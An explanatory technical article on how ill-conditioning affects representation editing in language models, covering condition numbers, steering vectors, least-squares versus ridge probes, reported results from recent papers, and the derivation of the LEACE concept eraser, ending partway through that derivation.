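# Ill-conditioning in representation editing and concept erasure

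## What it means for an edit to a model's activations to be ill-conditioned

Representation editing changes how a trained neural network behaves by altering its activations, the numbers it computes partway through processing an input. Researchers use it on large language models to make answers more truthful or more polite, for example, and to test whether a particular internal quantity causes a particular behaviour. Concept erasure, a related practice, transforms the activations so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on such methods and lists reliability among the remaining problems.

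Ill-conditioning, a concept from numerical analysis, is one possible explanation for unreliable edits. A problem is *ill-conditioned* when small errors or changes in its input produce large ones in its output. An edit involves solving several problems in sequence, and one can be ill-conditioned while the others are not. Anyone who attributes a failed edit to ill-conditioning therefore has to specify which problem is ill-conditioned.

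### Activations and the ways to edit them

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the route between the layers as a *residual stream*. Each part takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier parts added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An *activation* is this vector at a given layer and token position.

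The additive structure makes editing easy, since later layers process an added vector along with the rest. The stream also has no privileged axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get the same behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to sit in a single entry of the vector, so researchers look for directions instead.

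The most popular edit adds a vector. If h is the activation, the edited activation is

h + λv,

where v is the *steering vector* and the number λ is the *steering strength*. A common choice for v is the mean-difference vector: the average activation on examples with some property, minus the average on examples without it. When the examples are paired prompts with contrasting answers, the method goes by the name contrastive activation addition. The result depends on more than the concept. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) lists the groups of examples, the token positions and the normalisation rule as things that determine the direction.

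A second kind of edit projects a direction out:

h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) v.

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 1), the dot product h·v is 7 and v·v is 2, so the edit subtracts (3.5, 3.5) and leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to v. Unlike addition, which moves every activation by the same amount, projection moves each one by the size of its component along v.

The remaining option is to edit a weight matrix to change what it adds to the stream. Let W be a matrix whose output is added to the stream, m its input, and u a direction of length 1. Replacing W with W − uuᵀW changes the output from Wm to Wm − u(u·Wm). This is the projection formula again, but it now applies to every input because it is built into the weights. Because the stream is a sum, editing one matrix does not remove what other layers add along u.

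More generally, changing W by ΔW shifts the output by ΔW·m, so every weight edit is also an activation edit, with a shift that depends on the input. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) analysed this correspondence for small changes to an MLP. A shift applied before the MLP can imitate changes to its earlier matrices but misses the term that comes from changing its last one. A shift applied after the MLP can supply that term. They then trained small adapters that shift the activation after the whole layer, which came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04% of the parameters. The adapters compute a different shift for each input, so the result does not show that one fixed steering vector can do as well. The two kinds of edit also differ in principle, because a change to the MLP's weights leaves the incoming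 vector unchanged, while an edit after the layer acts on that vector and the MLP's contribution together.

### Singular values and the linear-system bound

Take all vectors of length 1 and multiply each by a matrix A. The results form an ellipsoid, and the lengths of its half-axes are the *singular values* of A, the factors by which A stretches vectors along its principal directions. Write σmax for the largest and σmin for the smallest. For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, such as an invertible covariance matrix, the singular values are simply the eigenvalues. The *condition number* of an invertible matrix is

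κ(A) = σmax/σmin = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖,

where ‖A‖ means the most that A can stretch any vector, which is σmax, and ‖A⁻¹‖ is accordingly 1/σmin. The smallest possible value is 1. A *singular* matrix, one that flattens some direction to nothing and so has no inverse, has an infinite condition number. Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, gives a useful way to picture the values in between: 1/κ is the relative distance from A to the nearest singular matrix.

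The condition number earns its name in the problem of solving Ax = b, where someone knows A, has measured b and wants x. Driscoll and Braun, in *Conditioning of linear systems*, derive the bound in a few lines. Suppose the measurement is off by Δb, so that the computed answer is off by Δx and A(x + Δx) = b + Δb. Subtracting Ax = b leaves A Δx = Δb, and hence ‖Δx‖ ≤ ‖Δb‖/σmin. Since b = Ax, we also have ‖b‖ ≤ σmax‖x‖. Combining the two gives

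‖Δx‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) · ‖Δb‖/‖b‖.

The relative error in the solution is at most the condition number times the relative error in the data. The two sides are equal for some choices of b and Δb, so improving the bound requires knowing more about the error. A similar bound holds for small errors in A itself. As a rule of thumb, the solution loses t digits of accuracy when the condition number is about 10ᵗ.

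A 4-by-4 matrix that numerical analysts have used as a test case since the 1940s, the Wilson matrix, shows the effect with small whole numbers. Its entries are the coefficients in this system of equations:

```
5x₁ +  7x₂ +  6x₃ +  5x₄ = 23
7x₁ + 10x₂ +  8x₃ +  7x₄ = 32
6x₁ +  8x₂ + 10x₃ +  9x₄ = 33
5x₁ +  7x₂ +  9x₃ + 10x₄ = 31
```

The eigenvalues of Wilson's matrix range from about 0.01015 to 30.29, and its condition number is about 2984. When the right-hand side of the linear system is b = (23, 32, 33, 31), the exact solution is x = (1, 1, 1, 1). Changing each entry of b by 0.01, to (23.01, 31.99, 33.01, 30.99), as in MathWorks' *Reviving Wilson's Matrix* (2018), changes the solution to (1.82, 0.50, 0.81, 1.11).

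The relative change is 0.033% in b and 49% in x, a magnification of nearly 1,500. The bound allowed x to change by up to 99%. The actual change was about half of that because only about half the length of Δb lay along the matrix's weakest direction, roughly (0.83, −0.50, −0.21, 0.12), in which the matrix shrinks vectors to 0.01015 of their length. An error of the same size lying wholly along one of the matrix's strong directions would have barely changed x.

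The wrong answer also passes the obvious check. Multiplying (1.82, 0.50, 0.81, 1.11) by the Wilson matrix gives a vector that matches the original b to within a hundredth in every entry. Driscoll and Braun note that, in general, the gap between how well a solution fits the data and how close it is to the truth is a factor of the condition number. Anyone who judges a fitted edit by how well it fits the data should expect the same gap.

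### The condition number of a function

The layers that process an edited activation are not a matrix, so they need a broader definition. For a function f at a point x, the *relative condition number* is the worst ratio of relative output change to relative input change, in the limit of very small changes. When f is differentiable it equals

‖J‖ ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where J is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a function of one variable J is just the slope.

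Higham gives the logarithm as an example. Its relative condition number is 1/|log x|, which is about 100 at x = 1.01. Raising x by 0.1%, to 1.01101, increases its logarithm by 10%, from 0.00995 to 0.01095. The logarithm isn't steep at that point, where its slope is about 0.99. The relative change is large because the logarithm was close to zero before the change.

This matters for language models, whose final layer produces *logits*, one score per possible next token. Suppose someone measures a behaviour as the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". When the model gives the two almost equal logits, that difference is near zero, so its relative condition number will be huge even if it responds only weakly to edits. If they measure all the logits instead, adding the same constant to every logit changes ‖f(x)‖, and with it the relative condition number, without changing the model's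 probabilities. For edits, the *gain* is often more informative. It is the size of the output change per unit of activation change in a given direction. The largest gain over all directions is the largest singular value of J.

Higham notes that small changes to the input of an ill-conditioned function, meaning one with a large condition number, can produce large changes in its output but do not have to.

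### Forward gain and inverse error

The Wilson calculation solved for the input x from the output b. Computing b from x with the same matrix is well-conditioned at x = (1, 1, 1, 1). The relative condition number there is 30.29 × 2 / 60.02, or about 1.01, so a 1% change in x changes b by about 1% at most. Multiplying the earlier large error in x, (0.82, −0.50, −0.19, 0.11), by the matrix gives back a disturbance in b of length 0.02.

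Forward and inverse problems generally differ in this way. In *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, Melnyk and Neumayer (2026) call the known function from causes to measurements the *forward mapping*, and the task of recovering causes from measurements the *inverse problem*. One of their examples is a badly focused camera. Blurring a picture evens out small differences, so they have little effect on the output of the forward mapping. Undoing the blur therefore requires magnifying small differences, including those that come from noise.

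A matrix can magnify a change in its input by at most its largest singular value, σmax, and its inverse can magnify an error by at most 1/σmin, where σmin is the smallest singular value. The condition number is the ratio σmax/σmin, so we can't tell from it alone whether σmax is unusually large or σmin is unusually small.

| Matrix | σmax | σmin | Condition number | Most a change can grow going forward | Most an error can grow under inversion |
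|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 times the identity | 1000 | 1000 | 1 | 1000 times | 0.001 times |
| Diagonal, entries 1 and 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 time | 10,000 times |
| Wilson matrix | 30.29 | 0.01015 | 2984 | 30 times | 98.5 times |

The first matrix greatly amplifies every change to its input despite having a condition number of 1, the best possible, while the second has a high condition number and amplifies no change. The matrix that projects out a direction has one singular value of 0 and the rest equal to 1, so its condition number is infinite even though it never lengthens a vector. The infinite value means only that the removed component cannot be recovered.

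A large condition number therefore does not by itself mean that a small edit will have a large effect. The condition number matters for forward multiplication in one case, when x lies along the weakest direction of A. Ax is then tiny, and a small change to x along the strongest direction can change the output by much more than the size of Ax. Even then, the absolute change in the output is at most σmax times the size of the change to x.

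Estimating an edit from a finite set of examples, whether the edit is a vector to add or a matrix that erases a concept, is often an inverse problem. Running the network on the edited activation is a forward problem.

### Well-posed problems

At the start of the twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions a problem must meet to be worth trying to solve. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, state them for inverse problems: a solution exists for every possible set of data, the solution is unique, and it changes continuously as the data change. A problem is *well-posed* if it meets all three conditions and *ill-posed* otherwise.

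Activations have finitely many entries, and an invertible matrix of finite size always satisfies the continuity condition. But its inverse can still greatly amplify errors. This is ill-conditioning, the finite-dimensional counterpart of instability. Bednarski and Roith give the example of recovering a function's values at N points from its running total. The problem is continuous for every N, but errors can grow by a factor of more than N − 1, so a finer grid makes the conditioning worse.

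Uniqueness is the condition most obviously in doubt for steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the first-order approximation that adding λv to an activation changes the logits by λJv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. If a nonzero vector w satisfies Jw = 0, then v and v + w have the same effect on the logits to first order, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour which is the "real" direction for a concept.

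They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with mean-difference vectors for five traits such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random unit vector perpendicular to v changed the trait scores of the generated text by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also built a second vector for each trait by a different method. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the scores still differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

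The perpendicular test is good evidence that most directions have little effect on these traits. It is weaker evidence that J has an exact null space, because a vocabulary has far more entries than an activation, so J need not have any zero singular values. Very small singular values would be enough to produce these results, and uniqueness would then fail in practice even though it holds mathematically. The sentiment result is harder to interpret, because two vectors that barely changed the score would also look equivalent.

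*Regularisation* replaces an ill-posed or nearly ill-posed problem with a nearby well-posed one, as *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) describes. This introduces some bias into the answer. Ridge regularisation, for instance, adds a positive constant to a matrix's eigenvalues before inverting it. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the Wilson matrix's condition number from 2984 to about 276.

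### Where conditioning enters an edit

Conditioning first matters when estimating the direction. A mean-difference vector needs no matrix inversion, but subtracting two large, nearly equal quantities magnifies relative error. Suppose each group's average activation has length 100 and the two averages differ by a vector of length 2. A 1% error in one average has length 1, which is half the length of the difference. Methods that also multiply by the inverse covariance of the activations magnify any noise along *low-variance directions*, in which activations hardly vary across the data.

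An estimate can be bad without being ill-conditioned. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines how well the activation differences of individual training pairs agree with the steering vector made from them. It argues that where they agree poorly, no single direction represents the behaviour well. More data would then give a more precise average but would not make it a good summary, so the problem is using a single vector to model the behaviour.

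The operator that performs the edit also has its own conditioning. Adding a fixed vector λv preserves the distances between activations and multiplies any error in v by λ. A perpendicular projection cannot increase the distance between two activations, but an *oblique projection*, which removes a direction by moving points along a slanted line, can. If the line leans 60 degrees away from the perpendicular, some distances double, and the factor grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees. Erasers that take the covariance of the data into account generally use oblique projections.

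The rest of the network then processes the result. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained control of language models, treats everything after the edited layer as a single function from the activation to the logits. The aim is to raise one readout of those logits without changing a measure of general usefulness. The function can amplify changes in some directions far more than in others. A small error in v then has a large effect if it falls in a *high-gain direction* and almost no effect elsewhere, however carefully someone estimated the vector and chose the operator.

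In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied curvature, a quantity closely related to gain. They defined it as the second derivative, with respect to the steering vector, of a loss that measures the behaviour. They removed from each steering vector the part along the most sharply curved directions. In typical settings, the vector lost less than 3% of its length and kept a cosine similarity above 0.974 with the original, while the curvature along it fell by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions, and by a factor of 12 at most. However, the vector changed more than the 3% figure suggests. If the removed part is perpendicular to what remains, a cosine of 0.974 means that it could have up to 23% of the original vector's length.

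## Estimating the direction to edit

To edit a concept, one usually estimates a single direction from activations labelled for that concept. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which introduced an early method for making a model's answers more truthful, describes two natural choices. One is the mean-difference vector between activations for true and false statements. The other is the vector perpendicular to the decision boundary of a probe trained to tell the two groups apart.

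Fitting a probe by least squares, unlike computing the mean difference, requires inverting the activations' covariance matrix. This matrix is often nearly singular because the activations hardly vary along many directions.

### The mean difference and the least-squares probe

Subtract the average activation from every activation a, and the average target from every target value f. The target may be a number, such as a year, or a yes/no label coded as 1 and 0. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations, and let c be the vector of covariances between each entry of the activation and the target. A least-squares probe predicts f by the dot product w·a, and the weights with the smallest squared error are

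w = C⁻¹c.

For a yes/no label, c is the mean-difference vector multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples with the property. The least-squares probe therefore points in the direction of C⁻¹ times the mean difference. Fisher's linear discriminant, another common probe, inverts the covariance within each group instead. It points the same way as the least-squares probe because the two covariance matrices differ only by a term along the mean difference.

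The inversion improves the probe's readings. Suppose an activation has two entries, f + d and d, where f and d are unrelated and each has variance 1. The covariance vector c is (1, 0), so using it as a probe gives the first entry, which differs from f by d. The least-squares weights are (1, −1), which subtract d and recover f exactly.

The vector (1, −1) makes less sense as a steering vector. When f rises in this example, only the first entry changes, but adding (1, −1) also lowers the second. The directions (1, −1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart even though the covariance matrix has a harmless condition number of about 6.9. Good probes and good steering vectors can therefore differ even without ill-conditioning.

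### The weight on each principal direction

Ill-conditioning adds a different problem, noise. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse this problem separately along each of the data's *principal directions*, perpendicular axes along which the activation coordinates are uncorrelated. In these coordinates the squared error has no cross terms, so the best weight on each axis doesn't depend on the weights on the others.

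Take one principal direction v. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along it and fⱼ the target for that example. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights (not to be confused with the steering strength, also written λ above). The weight w on this direction minimises the sum of (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² over all n examples, plus λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (sum of zⱼfⱼ) / (sum of zⱼ² + λ),

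and dividing the top and bottom by n gives

w = covariance / (σv² + λ/n),

where the covariance is between z and f, and σv² is the variance along v. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares.

Now suppose v has nothing to do with the target. The true covariance is zero, but the covariance in the sample is an average of n random products, and its typical size is σvσf/√n, where σf is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, the weight on this irrelevant direction is typically

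(σvσf/√n) / σv² = σf/(σv√n).

As the variance shrinks, the noise in the numerator falls in proportion to σv and the denominator in proportion to σv², so the weight grows without limit. A penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator at least λ/n. The weight is then at most about σvσf√n/λ, which goes to zero with σv.

Suppose we have a sample of 8,000 examples and a target with variance 1. Direction A has variance 4 and a real covariance of 1 with the target. Direction B has variance 10⁻⁶ and no real relation to the target, so its covariance in the sample is noise, typically about 0.0000112.

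| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Covariance with the target in the sample | 1 | 0.0000112 |
| Least-squares weight (λ = 0) | 0.25 | 11.2 |
| Ridge weight (λ = 8) | 0.25 | 0.011 |

Least squares gives the irrelevant direction, B, about 45 times the weight of the useful direction, A, so the resulting vector is 88.7 degrees away from A. A ridge penalty of λ = 8 sets λ/n to 0.001, which is a thousand times the variance of B but negligible compared with the variance of A. The ridge vector is only 2.6 degrees away from A.

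The problem is hard to see in the predictions. Because activations vary so little along B, its large weight moves a typical prediction by only 0.011, compared with 0.5 for A. B also slightly improves the fit, since it happens to explain one part in 8,000 of the target's variance. These chance improvements add up over the thousands of directions in a large model. With 4,096 directions and 8,000 examples, least squares can fit about half the variance of a random target.

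The mean difference avoids the blow-up because it never divides by a variance. With two groups of equal size, its sampling error along a direction is typically 2σv/√n, so the error is smallest where the activations vary least. If the target in the example were a label coded +1 and −1, the mean difference would be 2 along A, with an error of about 0.00002 along B. The larger errors along high-variance directions can matter when there are few examples.

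### Probes that read a quantity without controlling it

Emneby and colleagues tested whether probes with this problem can steer a network. They compared least-squares and ridge probes with directions from *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions along which an intervention changes the network's output as intended. Unlike the probes, DAS is not trained to decode anything.

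The first network Emneby and colleagues used was a small transformer with four layers and 64-entry activations. Other researchers had trained it on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves among hidden states (three in this case) and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the *belief state*. Researchers can compute the belief state exactly, along with the correct next-symbol probabilities for any belief, so they know what a perfect edit would do. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on every sequence of one to eight symbols, weighting each by its probability, so there was no sampling error. They then steered the network from three starting beliefs toward each of 496 target beliefs and compared its predictions with the correct ones.

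The second was Llama-2-7B, which they probed for the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Each prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. They took the 4,096-entry activation in layer 8 at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they replaced one person's coordinate along it with another person's and checked whether the model's expected decade moved to the second person's.

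In the table below, decoding error and intervention error are mean squared errors. The decoding error for DAS is that of a linear readout fitted to the directions it found. In the small transformer, each method finds a plane instead of a single direction, and the table gives the larger of the two angles between the planes.

| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
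|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

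The least-squares probes decoded best, but editing with them had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, their intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. In the small transformer, the ridge probe decoded about 40 times worse than the least-squares probe but steered about 110 times better.

The ridge probes in the table had the lowest intervention error among about a dozen penalties, so we should expect them to steer better than least squares. The angles between the ridge and DAS directions are stronger evidence. Each ridge probe was trained only to decode, and the intervention results were used only to choose among the probes. But the chosen probe for Llama lay within 27 degrees of a direction that DAS found by a completely different criterion, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

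Testing the probes on new data reveals the problem in Llama but not in the small transformer. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the Llama probes on 80% of the data, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on those examples to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe had a lower error on held-out sequences than the ridge probe (0.00043 against 0.0049), but it still couldn't steer the network.

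The distribution of the weights fits the formula. In the small transformer, one principal direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight of the least-squares probe. Its covariance with the target cannot come from sampling noise, because the data included every sequence. Emneby and colleagues do not identify the source. Numerical error is one candidate, since a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ is below the rounding error of a number near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 fell outside that range, compared with about 11 expected by chance alone. Most directions therefore look like noise for this target, but a minority do not.

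Directions that have no effect individually might still have one in combination. To check, the researchers ran DAS again but restricted it to combinations of the directions that least squares had weighted most heavily. It found none that changed the output, either among the top 7 directions in the small transformer or the top 100 in Llama. The 7 directions held over 99.9% of the squared weight, but the 100 held only 34.8%, so the Llama check is less complete.

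The best ridge probe for Llama gave little weight to the largest principal direction, which has a variance of 25,570, so ridge regression does not always give the most weight to the directions that vary most. But too large a penalty also made the Llama probe worse. This is probably partly because the weights become proportional to the covariances as λ grows, and noise in a covariance is largest along high-variance directions. By the formula above, an unrelated direction with a variance of 25,570 would have a chance covariance of about 1.8 in a sample of 8,000, which is more than the real covariance of direction A in the worked example.

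Emneby and colleagues caution that their mathematics shows only that unpenalised probes are prone to this failure, not that ridge probes find the directions a network uses or that those directions have high variance. Even the best direction in Llama gave only partial control, leaving about half of the intervention error. They tested one large model, and their theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes in practice use logistic regression.

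### Why the noisy direction did nothing

The badly estimated direction had almost no effect here, so an ill-conditioned estimate can make an edit fail silently rather than produce wild effects.

Part of the reason is the size of the edits. In the small transformer, Emneby and colleagues made the shortest edit that moves the probe's readout by the desired amount. Large weights make that edit very short. In the worked example, raising the readout by 1 takes a step of length 0.09 along the least-squares direction, compared with 4 along the ridge direction. The shorter step is almost entirely along B, so it moves the activation by only 0.002 along A, the direction that carries the concept, even though the readout changes by the full amount.

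In Llama, each edit replaced one person's coordinate with another's, so it moved the activation only as far as people differ along that direction. The standard deviation of the coordinate was 0.14 for the least-squares direction and 1.96 for the ridge direction, so the ridge edits were typically about 13 times longer.

Neither test covers the common practice of rescaling a steering vector to length 1 and then increasing the steering strength until the output changes. Doing this with the least-squares vector would push activations far outside their usual range along low-variance directions. The result could range from no change to a large off-target effect, depending on the network's gain along those directions, which we can't infer from their low variance.

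### When reading and steering favour different directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in a way that avoids the problem of unequal edits. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using the family of directions

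(C + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here C is the within-group covariance, I is the identity matrix, Δμ is the mean difference, and λ corresponds to λ/n in the formula for the weights. A small λ gives approximately Fisher's discriminant, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so C was singular and some penalty was necessary. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension.

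In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions were best at detecting the concept when λ was near τ. At that setting, a random example with the property scored higher than a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

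The two-entry example probably explains this gap. A probe gains accuracy by subtracting unrelated variation, which turns it away from the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker were able to predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the part of the edit along the mean difference matters. Amplified noise is an unlikely cause because, at λ = τ, every variance in the denominator is at least the average variance, so directions like B get little weight.

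The results for sentiment are less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions in between steered 27 to 56% better. But the probes used full reviews, while the steering prompts used only their opening words. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in two of the three models, and the direction at λ = τ fell to between 22 and 54% of the mean difference's effect. In the matched test for truthfulness in Gemma, however, the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference, whose own effect had dropped by two thirds. Sadeghi and Becker note that Gemma's mean difference has a large component that is useful for neither reading nor steering. Some penalised inversion can help in such cases because it reduces the weight on high-variance directions.

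Most probe directions have some effect on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the output responds to small steps of equal length, for 50 concepts in four language models. The output responded 37.6% more strongly to probe directions than to random directions, and 26.4% more strongly to mean differences than to probe directions. They also trained probes restricted to the 128 directions with the highest average gain. This lowered median accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but improved median steering scores by 17 to 118%, depending on the model. The restricted probes often did about as well as mean differences, which require no gain measurements.

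A theorem in a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group, gives another reason to use the mean difference. Suppose the model represents its own version of a concept with an unknown linear function that predicts our labels better than a constant guess. Adding the mean difference increases the value of every such function, while adding any other direction would decrease at least one. The result doesn't require a covariance matrix. However, it uses the true averages, so it doesn't account for sampling error, and it guarantees only the sign of the change, which may be very small.

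Mean differences and logistic-regression probes sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the mean differences with the probes' weights. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups of activations overlapped more.

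The mean difference is not always the best direction for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resolves conflicting instructions. In that study, the mean difference separated the groups best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored 0.530, which none of the four achieved alone. Averaging probes from different tasks tends to cancel what is specific to each task, including noise, which a mean difference over the pooled data may keep.

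### Choosing the penalty by accuracy or by effect

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a logistic probe that uses the ridge penalty with the highest accuracy on a validation set. Logistic regression also needs a penalty because it otherwise has no finite solution when some boundary separates the two groups perfectly, as often happens when activations have more entries than there are examples. In that case, scaling up that boundary's weights always reduces the loss.

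They measured how much the direction changes when the data change. For three models, six datasets and every layer, they refitted the probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the examples, and computed the average cosine similarity between the resulting directions, ignoring sign. The median over the 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for a logistic probe with a fixed penalty, and RAPTOR was more stable in 15 of the 18. Averaged across layers, mean differences were more stable than RAPTOR, but at each method's most stable layer both medians rounded to 1.00. RAPTOR classified more accurately, averaging 86.6% at the best layer, about 4 percentage points above the mean difference.

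A similarity of 0.90 is less reassuring than it sounds, because any two of the refitted probes shared about 80% of their training examples. If the noise in a probe behaves like the noise in an average, the two probes would also share about 80% of their noise, and probes trained on entirely separate samples would have a similarity of only about 0.5. This estimate is rough, but comparing directions from samples that do not overlap would better test whether a new dataset would give a similar direction.

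Stability also does not prove that a direction steers the model. Gao and colleagues report that steering reached its target in every case, but this was guaranteed because the target was a probability computed by the probe itself and they chose the steering strength to reach it. In a separate test, a language model judged the sentiment of generated text, and RAPTOR gave stronger control than a method that represents a concept as a distribution of directions. That test did not include the mean difference.

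RAPTOR divides each entry of the activation by its standard deviation before fitting the probe. It then divides each probe weight by the same number, so that the probe gives the right outputs on the original activations. Converting a displacement back to the original units requires multiplying by the standard deviation instead. Using the converted weights as a steering vector therefore makes the vector relatively larger in the entries where activations vary least.

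Checking validation accuracy would have exposed the problem with the least-squares probe in Llama-2-7B but not in the small transformer, where the probe that couldn't steer was the more accurate one on new data. Sometimes accuracy hardly depends on the penalty. In *Detection Without Correction (2026)*, a hallucination probe's accuracy measure varied by at most 0.8% as the penalty changed by a factor of 10,000, and steering along the probe's direction did not correct the errors at the one layer and position tested. In Sadeghi and Becker's results, a penalty chosen for reading would usually have been several times too small for steering.

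Emneby and colleagues instead recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one with the best intervention effect. This requires measuring whether the edit had the intended effect, which is easy for birth decades but harder for something like honesty. They chose the penalty and reported the final intervention error on the same data, so the reported error is probably slightly too low, though choosing among only a dozen candidates limits overfitting. General rules for setting λ also apply to concept erasers built with an inverse covariance, as does the related practice of shrinking the covariance matrix toward a simpler one.

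*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which steers the chemical properties of molecules in the latent space of a generative model, estimates its steering directions with ordinary least squares because a ridge penalty may shrink or rotate the vector. Shrinking is harmless if one sets the steering strength separately. Rotation is a reasonable concern when every direction has ample variance, which is more likely in that kind of model because its training encourages latent variables to have similar variances. In the two networks of Emneby and colleagues, however, the penalty rotated the vector from one that had no effect to one that worked.

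## Building a concept eraser from data

An eraser must specify what to subtract from every possible activation, whereas a steering vector is a single direction. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a standard method, uses the least-squares probe to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean-difference vector. If the probe and the mean-difference vector point in very different directions, the eraser can make huge changes to activations unlike the ones used to fit it.

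### Linear guardedness and equal averages

The goal is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that activations have this property exactly when every class has the same average activation. For two classes, this means the mean-difference vector δ is zero.

One half of the proof assumes that every class has the same average representation, so a linear predictor's average output is also the same for every class. By Jensen's inequality, if the loss is convex, as squared error is, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average output. The predictor therefore does no better than always guessing its average output.

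For the other half, suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under the log loss used in logistic regression. Then small changes to the weights of the constant predictor cannot reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to each weight must be zero. With two classes, these slopes are the entries of −p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of examples with the property, so δ must be zero.

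Now let μ be the average activation, and suppose an eraser replaces h with h − Q(h − μ) for some matrix Q. The mean difference becomes δ − Qδ, so the eraser guards the concept exactly when Qδ = δ. Many matrices satisfy this condition. Take any vector g that is not perpendicular to δ, and let

Q = δgᵀ / (g·δ).

This matrix measures the activation along g and returns the corresponding multiple of δ, which the eraser subtracts. Setting g = δ gives the perpendicular projection. LEACE uses g = Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the least-squares probe, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (written C above).

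### Whiten, project, unwhiten

The LEACE formula comes from three steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. This *whitens* the activations, giving them variance 1 in every direction. The mean difference becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ.
2. Find the component of the whitened activation along the whitened mean difference, using a perpendicular projection.
3. Multiply that component by Σ^(1/2) to return it to the original units, and subtract it from the original activation.

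Multiplying the matrices together gives

Q = δ(Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

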